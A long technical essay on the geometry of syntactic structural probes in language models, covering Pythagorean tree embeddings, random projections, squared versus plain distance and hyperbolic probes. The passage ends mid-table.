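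Another kind of distance, *effective resistance*, has a square root that always fits into Euclidean space, even when the network has loops. On a tree, it equals tree distance. If every edge is a one-ohm resistor, the effective resistance between two nodes is the voltage difference that drives one unit of current from one to the other. In a tree, the current has only one route, and resistors in series add up, so the effective resistance is the number of edges on the path. In a network with loops, the current can divide between routes, which lowers the resistance. The two verbs in the example above are two edges apart, but three parallel routes of two ohms each connect them, so their effective resistance is 2/3.

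*Effective Resistance in Simplicial Complexes as Bilinear Forms* (2025) credits the geometric interpretation to Miroslav Fiedler and to Sharpe and Moore (1968). In this interpretation, the nodes are the corners of a simplex, and the distance between two corners is the square root of the effective resistance between those nodes. Devriendt (2020), in *Effective resistance is more than distance*, reviews how this simplex relates to a matrix called the graph Laplacian. For trees, the simplex is the canonical embedding.

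The *graph Laplacian* L is a square table with a row and a column for each node. It has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge, and 0 everywhere else. Every row adds up to zero, so L has no ordinary inverse, but it has a pseudo-inverse $L^\dagger$, which undoes L for any list of numbers that adds up to zero. The effective resistance between nodes i and j is

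$$R_{ij} = L^\dagger_{ii} + L^\dagger_{jj} - 2L^\dagger_{ij},$$

a formula that Tarasov (2026), in *Resistance distance and its generalizations*, gives for electrical networks in general. The right-hand side has the same form as the squared distance between two points, $\|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot y$. So $L^\dagger$ is the Gram matrix of a set of points whose squared distances are the effective resistances. Its rows also add up to zero, which puts the average of the points at the origin. On a tree, these points are the canonical embedding with its centre moved to the origin.

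For a tree, we can prove this without using electricity. Let Q be a table with a row for each word and a column for each edge, with +1 at the edge's lower word, −1 at its upper word and 0 elsewhere. Then $QQ^T = L$. Let X hold the centred coordinates of the canonical embedding, one row per word. Each row of $Q^TX$ is a child's position minus its parent's, and these edge vectors form the identity matrix. X therefore inverts $Q^T$ on centred coordinates, so the centred Gram matrix $XX^T$ inverts $QQ^T$ there, which means $XX^T = L^\dagger$.

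If we keep the root at the origin instead, an ordinary inverse is enough. Delete the root's row and column from L, and the inverse of what remains is the table of shared path lengths. In the oil sentence, "The" and "field" connect to the other words only through "has", so they form a separate block:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

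The left-hand matrix shows that "The" has one neighbour and "field" has two, and that an edge joins them. The right-hand matrix contains their depths, 2 and 1, and the single edge that their paths from the root share. The left-hand matrix describes only which words are joined by an edge, but its inverse gives distances across the whole tree.

The Laplacian also determines the overall proportions of the embedding. The points spread out most along eigenvectors of L, and the variance along each is 1 divided by its eigenvalue. For a chain of eight words, the eigenvalues are $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/8)$ for k = 1 to 7. The longest axis accounts for 63 per cent of the total variance, and the two longest together account for 79 per cent. The words keep their chain order along the longest axis, but the two ends of the chain are on the same side of the second. A two-dimensional plot of an exact embedding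 of the oil sentence would therefore show an arc.

### A theorem found several times

Mathematicians had the tools for this result long before anyone applied it to trees or language. According to Tingley's *Metric Transformations of the Real Line* (1985), in 1935 W. A. Wilson introduced the idea of systematically changing all the distances in a space. Schoenberg's negative-type criterion followed in 1937, but it proves that an embedding exists without showing what it looks like.

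In 1938 John von Neumann and Schoenberg came close to describing the case of a single unbranched line. They found every continuous way of changing distances along the real line that lets the result fit into Euclidean space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions. They called the resulting shapes screw curves, since a helix is a typical example. One allowed change, taking the square root of every distance, produces a curve on which any two stretches that do not overlap are perpendicular, a continuous version of the chain in the oil sentence. They also identified which changes need only finitely many dimensions. The square root needs infinitely many, which agrees with the count for trees, where each additional edge in a chain needs another dimension.

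Biologists reached the result while looking for ways to compare species statistically. They often convert an evolutionary tree into a table of distances, then run an analysis that assumes the distances are Euclidean. De Vienne, Aguileta and Ollier (2011), in *Euclidean nature of phylogenetic distance matrices*, showed that taking the square root of every entry makes the distances Euclidean, even for trees in which a branch splits more than two ways. The square root also distorted the geometry less than other, more complicated corrections in use at the time.

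De Vienne and colleagues based their argument on a model of evolution in which a trait, such as body size, drifts at random along the branches of the tree. Two species share all the drift up to their last common ancestor and none after it. The covariance between their traits is therefore the length of the path they share from the root, which makes the covariance matrix Σ the same as the rooted Gram matrix. Layer and Rhodes found a gap in the argument, which had treated Σ as equal to the centred Gram matrix H. The two cannot be equal, because Σ depends on the position of the root and H does not.

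The smallest case shows the difference. For two species, each one unit from their common ancestor,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correct relation is $H = F\Sigma F$, where multiplying by $F$ on both sides subtracts the averages of the rows and columns. This follows because the tree distance between species i and j is $\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}$, and subtracting the averages removes the first two terms. The conclusion of the 2011 paper is still correct. Layer and Rhodes avoided the evolutionary model and gave the coordinates directly, which led them to the results on angles and perpendicular subspaces.

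They also applied the geometry to BIONJ, a popular method for building evolutionary trees that repeatedly merges two species into one. In the embedding, each merger amounts to choosing the point on the line between the two species that is closest to the centre of the others. This led to new variants of the method, but in tests on simulated DNA the variants did about as well as the original.

Maehara's *Euclidean embeddings of finite metric spaces* (2013) gives another version of the theorem, which Coenen and colleagues cite as independent of their own. Capdeville's account of Gram matrices and negative type follows Maehara's paper. The biologists had started with a tree and looked for points to represent it, whereas in 2019 Coenen and colleagues started with the points Hewitt and Manning had obtained from BERT and used the theorem to work out what shape to expect.

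Dependency trees are easier to compare with the canonical embedding than evolutionary trees, because every node is a word with its own vector. Researchers can subtract the vectors at the two ends of any edge and compare the result directly with the embedding. Biologists usually have data only for the species at the tips of the tree, not for the ancestors at its branching points. Four species at the tips of a tree with two branching points span three dimensions, while the full tree needs five, so most of the perpendicular edges can't be observed directly.

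## How many dimensions does a tree need, and will random directions do?

An exact Pythagorean embedding of the parse tree of a sentence with n words takes n − 1 dimensions, one for each edge, so a 50-word sentence needs 49. BERT-large reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and its vectors have 1,024 dimensions, which is enough to exactly embed the tree of any sentence it can read.

Reducing the number of dimensions distorts short distances most. If we project the edges of the canonical embedding onto any r of its dimensions, their squared lengths add up to exactly r, so the average falls from 1 to r/(n − 1). For the oil sentence, the two longest axes keep 79 per cent of the variance but only two sevenths (29 per cent) of the squared length of the edges. This projection preserves the overall shape but places words that are neighbours in the tree much too close together. Scaling it up to correct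 the edges would make the long distances too long.

Random directions avoid this problem. They shrink long and short distances by roughly the same factor, so a single rescaling corrects them all.

### Random branches

Coenen and colleagues turned this idea into a construction that they call a *random branch embedding*. It puts the root at the origin and every other word at its parent's position plus a random vector:

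$$f(t_0) = 0, \qquad f(t_i) = v_i + f(\text{parent}(t_i)).$$

In d dimensions, each coordinate of $v_i$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length of a step is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1/d each, so it averages 1. The inner product of two steps averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The angle between two steps therefore typically differs from a right angle by about 2 degrees for d = 1,024 and about 7 degrees for d = 64.

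To find the error in a distance, take two words that are m edges apart. As in the exact construction, any shared part of their paths from the root cancels. What remains is a sum of m independent Gaussian vectors, some of them reversed, which makes no difference because the distribution is symmetric. Each coordinate of the sum is Gaussian with variance m/d, so we can write the squared distance as

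$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2 = \frac{m}{d}\,(z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2),$$

where the $z_i$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance therefore has mean m and variance $(m/d)^2 \cdot 2d = 2m^2/d$, which makes its standard deviation

$$m\sqrt{2/d}.$$

| Tree distance | Standard deviation, d = 64 | Standard deviation, d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
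| m = 10 | 1.77 | 0.44 |

The typical error is thus about 18 per cent of the distance in 64 dimensions and 4 per cent in 1,024, however far apart the words are.

The 2019 paper correctly derives a Gaussian with variance m/d per coordinate, but then gives the wrong standard deviation for its squared length, $\sqrt{m/2k}$. The theorem never defines k. If k means d, the printed formula gives 0.28 for ten steps in 64 dimensions, but the correct value is 1.77. The embedding is still approximately Pythagorean, but long distances are much less accurate than they would be under the printed formula.

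The error grows in proportion to m rather than √m because the steps are not exactly at right angles to each other. Variation in step lengths adds 2m/d to the variance, and the imperfect right angles add 2m(m − 1)/d. For ten steps, the angles account for nine tenths of the variance. The paper's main text suggests random vectors of exactly unit length, which would remove the error for single edges but reduce the ten-step error only from 1.77 to 1.68.

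Errors of this size rarely change which edges the minimum spanning tree recovers. When two edges meet at a word, the tree gets one of them wrong if the two outer words are closer to each other than one of them is to the middle word. Given the distributions above, the chance of this is about 1 in 20 with 16 dimensions, 1 in 140 with 32 and 1 in 6,000 with 64. Mistakes over longer paths are rarer. A 20-word chain has 18 pairs of edges that meet, and a branching tree has more, but 64 random dimensions would still recover nearly every edge. BERT's probe misses more than one edge in six, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the reason.

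### A construction that needs only local information

The exact construction requires some coordination, because each new edge has to be perpendicular to every earlier one. Random steps don't need any. The note from Google PAIR uses this to build a tree gradually. Start with every word at a random point, and give each word its own fixed random vector. Then, in each round, move every child closer to its parent's current position plus the child's own vector. If each move covers a fraction α of the gap, the update for a child c with parent p is

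$$x_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x_c + \alpha\,(x_p + v_c).$$

With α = 1 in the oil sentence, "field" and "reserves" reach their correct positions relative to "has" in the first round. "The" and "of" follow in the second, and "21", which is five edges below the root, is in place after the fifth. A smaller α produces the same arrangement more gradually. Each update uses only the parent's position and the child's vector, but we have to know which word is the parent, so the procedure can only lay out a parse we already have. It does not show whether a language model does anything similar.

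Biologists use the same construction to model drifting traits, with each trait as one coordinate. Layer and Rhodes describe this model as a diffusion process. Along an edge of length 1, a trait changes by a Gaussian amount with variance 1, so the squared difference between two species m apart averages m. A single trait estimates distances in the tree poorly, because the standard deviation of that squared difference is $m\sqrt{2}$, which is more than the distance. Averaging over 64 independent traits reduces the error to the 18 per cent in the table. The model also handles edges of different lengths, since a trait drifts further along a longer edge.

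### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

The size of the tree, n, does not appear in the error formula, so it does not affect the accuracy of any single pair of words. It matters only if we want every pair to be accurate at once, because a larger tree has more pairs that could be inaccurate. Both the paper and the PAIR note, however, call for a space with many more dimensions than the tree has nodes.

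A result that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 shows how slowly this requirement grows. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, we can map any n points in Euclidean space into d dimensions so that every squared distance stays within a fraction ε of its original value. In one standard version, it is enough to have

$$d \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}.$$

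The number of dimensions that the points started with does not matter, and n enters only through its logarithm.

The usual proof multiplies the points by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers. Doing this to the canonical embedding gives exactly the random branch embedding. If the matrix's columns are the random vectors $v_i$, multiplying the matrix by a word's vector of 0s and 1s adds up the $v_i$ for the edges on the word's path from the root.

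The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma's guarantee doesn't help with single sentences. Keeping every squared distance among 50 words within 50 per cent of its true value takes 188 dimensions by the lemma's formula, but 49 are enough to reproduce the distances exactly. With a 50 per cent error allowed, the lemma saves dimensions only for trees with more than about 270 nodes. For a tree with a million nodes, the formula gives 664 dimensions. The 18 per cent error in 64 dimensions is for a typical pair of words, whereas the lemma limits the error for every pair.

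### How many dimensions the probe uses

Hewitt and Manning measured how many dimensions their probe needs by training probes with different numbers of rows in B. With k rows, the probe space has at most k dimensions. Parsing accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows. For BERT-large, 64 rows are one sixteenth of the full matrix. ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large all needed about the same number, although BERT-base has shorter vectors than the other two. Hewitt and Manning found this curious and left it to future work.

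The theorem seems to explain this. Their Spearman correlation for distances covers sentences of up to 50 words, whose trees need up to 49 dimensions, and 64 is the next power of two. The theorem would also explain the similarity between models, since the number of dimensions needed would depend on the sentences and not on the network.

But the figure of 49 is for one sentence, and the probe uses the same matrix for every sentence. If all sentences used the same 49 directions for their edges, 49 dimensions would be enough for the whole treebank. If they used different directions, the probe could need many more, up to the full 1,024. The theorem allows either case. It is also about exact copies of trees, and BERT's copies are not exact. Hewitt and Manning stopped at 50 words because longer sentences are rare, so the longest sentences probably have little effect on the average score.

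Other explanations lead to similar numbers. Random steps would recover nearly every edge with 64 dimensions, almost regardless of sentence length. The number of grammatical relations is another candidate. Vigneaux and colleagues count 42 types in the training and development parts of the treebank, so if each type had its own direction, 42 dimensions would hold them all. (That would not be a canonical embedding, in which two edges of the same type still have to be perpendicular.)

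The plateau may not even be specific to trees. Coenen and colleagues trained a different kind of probe on BERT-base to bring together uses of a word that have the same meaning, then measured how often a simple classifier chose the right meaning. They also tried random matrices of the same sizes:

| Dimensions | Trained probe, accuracy (%) | Random matrix, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
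| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The trained probe loses almost no accuracy down to 128 dimensions, and this task involves no tree that would require n − 1 dimensions. Even a random matrix keeps most of the accuracy at 64 dimensions, which is expected if random projections roughly preserve distances. The comparison is imperfect because the untransformed vectors already score 71.1, which leaves the probe little room to improve. Still, a plateau at around 100 dimensions is weak evidence for any particular account of parse trees.

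Splitting the scores by sentence length would be a better test. If the n − 1 requirement causes the plateau, a 16-dimensional probe should do well on sentences of up to 17 words and get steadily worse on longer ones. Hewitt and Manning's curve combines all lengths, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Newer models

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating the rank experiment on a more recent model. Its "Polar Probe" keeps the squared-distance loss and adds a second term that favors parallel edges when the grammatical relation is the same and perpendicular edges when it differs. The paper tests probes of different dimensions on Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, four times as many as BERT-large's. The best results came at about 128 dimensions, so the larger vectors did not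 need a much larger probe space. The second term makes this result hard to compare directly with the earlier one, because distances alone might need fewer dimensions than distances and relation types together.

Other studies set the number of dimensions in advance. Vigneaux and colleagues used 64 for all five of their models, citing the 2019 paper, and Chen and Chin used 64 for models with up to 27 billion parameters. The 2019 result has become a convention, and scores at a single setting cannot show whether larger models would benefit from more.

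Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, offer indirect evidence from 32 models. They fitted a structural probe with 256 dimensions and another that keeps the model's full width, then checked how well each probe's scores predicted a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The wider probe did not predict this better overall, and they suggest that its extra dimensions are superfluous. I would be cautious about drawing that inference from this result alone, because neither probe's scores explained more than 5 per cent of the variation between models.

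Both probes had some predictive power on only one grammatical test, the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. On that test, the wider probe explained 36 per cent of the variation and the narrower one 27 per cent.

Work on other kinds of tree has used far fewer dimensions. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models small binary trees with three or seven nodes and asked for the path from one node to another. They reduced the models' vectors to 10 dimensions, then fitted a probe with 2 to 5 dimensions to make ordinary distance, rather than squared distance, match tree distance. The probe worked well on the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, although an exact Pythagorean embedding of seven nodes requires six dimensions.

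The task explains much of the difference. Dawes and colleagues used only the vectors for nodes on the path in the model's answer, and half of the tasks asked for a single shortest path, which is a chain and so fits on a line under ordinary distance. Keeping more than 10 dimensions at the first stage improved the fit, but removing the additional directions had less effect on the model's answers. The best fit can therefore require more dimensions than the model relies on.

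## Why does the probe do better when it is trained on squared distance?

Squaring the distances under a fixed matrix B does not change the spanning tree, so any gain from squaring must come from training. Training the probe on squared distance produces a different B, which is better for some reason.

No published table seems to compare the two versions of the Euclidean probe, so it is unclear how much better the squared version does. Hewitt and Manning add only that squaring the distance was important for recreating the exact tree distances and depths. Later researchers mostly adopted squared distance on that basis. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues give the formula with plain distance but say in a footnote that they trained on squared distance because Hewitt and Manning had found in 2019 that it worked better. *Probing Syntax in Large Language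 Models* (2025) still uses squared distance.

There are two main explanations, and both could be partly right. Squared distance may be able to match the tree distances where plain distance can't, or plain distance may have a good solution that gradient descent fails to find. One test would be to start plain-distance training from the B that squared-distance training found. B should stay roughly where it is if gradient descent was the problem, but move towards a lower loss and a worse tree if plain distance can't match the tree distances.

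### Fit with a shared matrix

Plain distance cannot reproduce a branching tree exactly, but in small trees the errors need not change the spanning tree. The fit gets worse when the same matrix must be used for every sentence, because plain distance can then fail even on unbranched chains.

Suppose a model's vectors have two dimensions and the training data contain only four pairs of words. The table gives the difference between the two vectors in each pair, the tree distance, and the distances under three choices of B.

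| Difference | Tree distance | Squared distance, best B | Plain distance, solution 1 | Plain distance, solution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 4.58 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, −1) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total error** | | **0** | **1.58** | **2** |

Squared distance fits perfectly if B stretches the first coordinate by √2 and the second by √3. Plain distance cannot fit all four pairs. The third pair requires the two steps to point the same way, because steps of lengths 2 and 3 cover a distance of 5 only along a straight line. The fourth pair reverses one step, so it requires the two steps to point in opposite directions. Under squared distance, both pairs require a right angle between the steps, and reversing a step leaves that angle unchanged.

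The second plain-distance solution also puts the first two pairs in the wrong order, with the closer pair at 4 and the farther pair at 3. The choice of distance during training can change the tree in this way.

### Convexity

If v is the difference between two word vectors and t is their tree distance, the squared distance is $v^T A v$, where $A = B^T B$. This is linear in A because it is a sum of the entries of A, each multiplied by a fixed number. The error $|t - v^T A v|$ is therefore a convex function of A, and so is the sum of the errors over all pairs. The possible matrices A, those with no negative eigenvalues, also form a convex set. Every local minimum of the loss is therefore a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a poor one.

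Plain distance is the square root of that linear function. A square root is concave, so when the probe places two words too far apart, their error is concave in A, and the total error can have several minima. Both plain-distance solutions in the table are minima, since any small change to A increases the total error. Training could get stuck at the worse one, although it is shallow and a large step would escape it.

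Metric learning, the branch of machine learning that fits distance functions to data, often uses squared distance for this reason. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* that the structural probe is a case of metric learning.

The argument has a gap because Hewitt and Manning train B, not A, and the loss is not convex in B. In one dimension with a target of 1, for example, the loss is $|1 - b^2|$, which has minima at 1 and −1 and a peak between them. This doesn't matter for a full-size B, because a small change to B can produce any matrix close to the current A, so a local minimum in B is also a local minimum in A. But a B with 64 rows can produce only matrices A of rank 64 or less, which do not form a convex set, so the guarantee no longer holds.

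In practice, probes seem to do well without convexity. Hewitt and Manning's probe was about as accurate with 64 or 128 rows as with the full matrix. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, replaced B with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. This can produce the same distances, but a reviewer pointed out that the loss was no longer convex. On BERT-large, its distance Spearman was 0.842, against 0.843 for the standard probe. Both comparisons keep the square, and plain distance could have worse minima. Still, they weaken the case that convexity is why the probe does better with squared distance.

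### Which pairs have the most influence

The gradients of the two distances with respect to B are

$$\nabla_B \|Bv\|^2 = 2Bvv^T, \qquad \nabla_B \|Bv\| = \frac{Bvv^T}{\|Bv\|}.$$

Under an L1 loss, a pair's gradient depends on whether the pair is too close or too far apart, but not on the size of the error. The gradient with respect to B has size $2\|Bv\|\,\|v\|$ for squared distance and $\|v\|$ for plain distance, so squaring multiplies it by twice the pair's current distance in the probe space. The factor of 2 hardly matters, because Adam, the optimiser that Hewitt and Manning used, adjusts for the overall size of the gradient. But the other factor, distance, gives pairs that are far apart more influence. Near a perfect squared fit, words seven edges apart are √7 from each other, so squaring multiplies their gradient by about 2.6 times as much as it does for neighbours.

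Distant pairs already have most of the influence, because there are so many of them. In a 20-word sentence, only 19 of the 190 pairs are edges. If this weighting were the only reason squared distance helps, training on it should improve the distance Spearman more than the UUAS, which depends mainly on short distances.

### Noise

B is unlikely to remove everything in the word vectors that is unrelated to the tree. Suppose that each word's position in the probe space is its ideal position $x_i$ plus a random error $\varepsilon_i$. The errors are independent, average zero and have the same expected squared length $\sigma^2$ for every word. When we expand the square, the cross terms average zero, which leaves

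$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_i + \varepsilon_i - x_j - \varepsilon_j\|^2 = \|x_i - x_j\|^2 + 2\sigma^2 .$$

On average, noise thus adds the same amount to every squared distance, so their order stays the same. If $2\sigma^2 = 1$, the average squared distance rises from 1 to 2 for neighbours, from 2 to 3 for words two edges apart, and from 7 to 8 for words seven edges apart. With 64 dimensions and Gaussian noise, the standard deviations around these averages are about 0.31, 0.40 and 0.68, so the order mostly holds for individual pairs as well.

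Plain distances also stay in order, but they shift unevenly. If noise added 1 to every squared distance, words 1, 2 and 7 apart would move to roughly 1.41, 2.24 and 7.07 apart, so the short distances would grow most. For squared distance, adding a single trained constant to the formula would correct every pair. Hewitt and Manning's formula has no such constant, so their probe can compensate only by shrinking B, which makes distant pairs too close. Noise is therefore a reason to expect a simpler pattern of errors with squared distance, but it does not by itself explain why the probe produces a better tree.

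### The kernel probe

White and colleagues tested other distance functions by replacing the inner product in the probe with a kernel, a function that acts as an inner product in some other space. Their best results came from the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives the squared distance

$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ now sets the scale of the kernel. They fitted probes to the last layer of a multilingual BERT in six languages, with up to 12,000 sentences each.

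| Language | UUAS, linear (%) | UUAS, RBF (%) | DSpr., linear | DSpr., RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

UUAS rose significantly in every language, but the distance Spearman fell in three of the six. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism.

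I don't think the first conclusion follows. The RBF distance always increases when $\|B(h_i - h_j)\|$ does, so for a fixed B it ranks the pairs as the linear probe would and recovers the same tree. The gain must come from training a different B, perhaps helped by the regularisation that White and colleagues combined with the kernel. Hall Maudslay and colleagues saw an even larger effect of this kind, 11.1 points of UUAS in English, when they changed only the loss.

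The RBF result also shows that a good UUAS does not require a good fit to the tree distances. The squared RBF distance cannot exceed 2, so it cannot come close to a tree distance of 7. White and colleagues note that its gradient approaches zero for distant pairs, which makes training concentrate on nearby words. Squaring instead gives more weight to distant pairs. If a focus on nearby words raises the UUAS, this weighting should lower it, so gradient weighting is unlikely to explain any gain in UUAS from squaring.

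The comparison is hard to take further because White and colleagues print the training loss with plain distance and do not make clear whether they squared it. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the work because they could not tell how it computed distances. They designed a different RBF probe, which transforms each word's vector separately before comparing the vectors. On the last layer, it raised the UUAS from 66.7 to 69.7 for BERT-base and from 60.1 to 60.8 for BERT-large.

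### Hyperbolic distance

Hyperbolic space is curved so that the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with its depth. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a probe that maps each word vector linearly into 64 dimensions and then into a hyperbolic ball. They trained it on squared hyperbolic distance with the same L1 loss.

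| Vectors | UUAS, Euclidean (%) | UUAS, hyperbolic (%) | DSpr., Euclidean | DSpr., hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The hyperbolic probe did better on vectors that contain syntax and no better on ELMo's context-free vectors, so it was not simply learning to parse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the geometry of BERT's syntax may be closer to hyperbolic than Euclidean.

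An appendix to the same paper gives evidence against this suggestion. Chen and colleagues built a Euclidean probe from two linear maps with a simple non-linear function between them. On layer 7 of BERT-base, this raised the UUAS from 79.9 to between 84.0 and 84.5, depending on the function, and the distance Spearman to 0.88. Both scores match the hyperbolic probe's. The non-linear Euclidean probes also gained about three points on context-free vectors, so they may learn slightly more on their own, but the higher score does not require curved space.

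Chen and colleagues' paper provides little evidence about the exponent, because both kinds of probe use squared distance. They square the distance because Hewitt and Manning did. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite the paper for an explanation of how squared Euclidean distance relates to hyperbolic space, but it contains no such explanation. Chen and colleagues argue against Euclidean space because it has difficulty representing trees, but this applies to plain distance, not to the squared distance in their comparison.

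*Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT* (Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov, 2021) comes closest to testing the exponent. It compares hyperbolic probes trained without the square, including a version of Chen and colleagues' probe, with the standard structural probe on an English treebank of web text.

| | Squared | Not squared |
|---|---|---|
| **Euclidean** | UUAS 79.2, DSpr. 0.81 | no score |
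| **Hyperbolic** | no score | UUAS 78.8, DSpr. 0.84 |

Two other ways of mapping vectors into the hyperbolic ball gave nearly the same result, with a UUAS of 78.5 and a distance Spearman of 0.84. So a probe can do well without the square, at least in hyperbolic space. But two of the four combinations of exponent and geometry have no results, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

The pattern of scores fits the geometry. When three branches leave a word at 120 degrees to one another, two words one edge out on different branches are 1.73 apart in Euclidean space and 1.79 apart in this probe's hyperbolic space, while their distance in the tree is 2. At three edges out, the distances are 5.20 and 5.71, and the tree distance is 6. Hyperbolic space thus helps mainly with long distances, which affect the Spearman correlation more than the UUAS.

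These results support the fit explanation slightly more than the convexity one, since the unsquared hyperbolic probe does well without a convexity guarantee. However, its mapping into the ball is non-linear, and a non-linear step raised UUAS by about four points for Chen and colleagues. Auyespek and colleagues saw no such gain, so leaving out the square may have lowered their score by a few points. This is only a guess, because the two papers used different treebanks.

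### Can squared distance replace hyperbolic space?

Coenen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that Pythagorean embeddings could be a generally useful alternative to hyperbolic ones. In their note for Google PAIR, they call these embeddings "low-tech" but add that the number of dimensions limits the size of the tree. The usual view at the time, stated in Stanford DAWN's *Hyperbolic Embeddings with a Hopefully Right Amount of Hyperbole* (2018), was that hyperbolic space is better for trees than any Euclidean space, but that comparison is about preserving distances rather than their squares.

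The suggestion holds up well for parse trees in a space of 64 or more dimensions. Auyespek and colleagues found that the advantage of hyperbolic probes faded above 16 dimensions. Their argument for hyperbolic space is that the $2^k$ nodes of a binary tree of depth k eventually outnumber $(2k)^d$, a measure of the volume available in d Euclidean dimensions. With d = 64, this happens only in trees more than 660 levels deep.

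Hyperbolic space works much better than Euclidean space in very few dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained two-dimensional probes on BERT-base to predict distance and depth together. The Euclidean probe reached a UUAS of 24.3 and a distance Spearman of 0.51, while the hyperbolic probe reached 40.5 and 0.70. Both probes score low, but the difference matters for drawing a tree on a flat page or storing a very large hierarchy in short vectors. Hyperbolic distances can also approximate tree distances directly, which Auyespek and colleagues consider easier to interpret than a match that holds only after squaring.

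## What do pictures of BERT's parse trees show?

Coenen and colleagues drew BERT's parse trees and found that they looked like flattened versions of the canonical embedding. This resemblance can seem more significant than it is, because a flat picture loses much of a tree's shape and the probe was trained on parse trees. Their measurements of edge length over many sentences are more informative.

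### Drawing a tree in two dimensions

Each picture starts from a Penn Treebank sentence and its dependency tree. Coenen and colleagues ran the sentence through BERT-large, took the word vectors from layer 16 and multiplied them by Hewitt and Manning's probe matrix. This gives a point in 1,024 dimensions for each word.

The pictures use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to plot the points in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. These two directions become the axes of the picture. The results from two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, were harder to interpret.

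A line joins each pair of words that share an edge in the true tree, and its colour shows how far their distance departs from the tree distance. Dotted lines join words that share no edge but were much closer than expected before the projection. A reader could not spot these pairs by eye, because PCA can only shorten distances and words that overlap in the picture may not have been close before the projection. Words on opposite sides of the picture really are far apart.

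Coenen and colleagues compared BERT's picture of the oil sentence with a canonical embedding of the sentence's parse tree, a random branch embedding, and points placed independently at random. BERT's picture resembled both tree embeddings but not the random points.

### Prepositions that sit too close

The dotted lines often joined a word to a preposition. Google PAIR's examples join "part" to "of", "same" to "as" and "sale" to "of". Edges between two nouns tended to have the opposite error, with the nouns too far apart.

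Both patterns could come from a mismatch between two ways of drawing parse trees. In the Stanford scheme, which Hewitt and Manning used to train the probe, the phrase "part of the plan" has a link from "part" to "of" and another from "of" to "plan". In a newer scheme, Universal Dependencies, "part" links directly to "plan", and "plan" links to "of". A probe that had learned the Stanford trees perfectly would put "part" and "of" at squared distance 1, and "part" and "plan" at 2. These distances are swapped in a Universal Dependencies tree, so compared with that tree, the probe would seem to put the preposition too close to "part" and the two nouns too far apart.

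The dotted lines suggest that this happened. They join only words that share no edge, yet one joins "part" and "of", which would share an edge in a Stanford tree. Coenen and colleagues also use the label "compound:prt", which belongs to Universal Dependencies, when they report edge lengths. They use Stanford labels elsewhere in the paper, so the explanation is not certain, but redrawing the pictures with Stanford trees would settle it.

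Hewitt and Manning had described the choice of head in a prepositional phrase as somewhat arbitrary, and hoped that probing for distance could reveal a different choice in a model's vectors. If the schemes were mixed up, the dotted lines show only that the probe matched the trees it was trained on, not that the vectors encode a different choice.

### Edge lengths by grammatical relation

To go beyond single pictures, Coenen and colleagues averaged the squared length of the edges for each grammatical relation over a set of Penn Treebank sentences. In an exact Pythagorean embedding every average would be 1. The measured averages ran from about 1.2 to about 2.5. These are the relations they name at the two ends of the range:

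| Relation | Example | Average squared length | Usual gap in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
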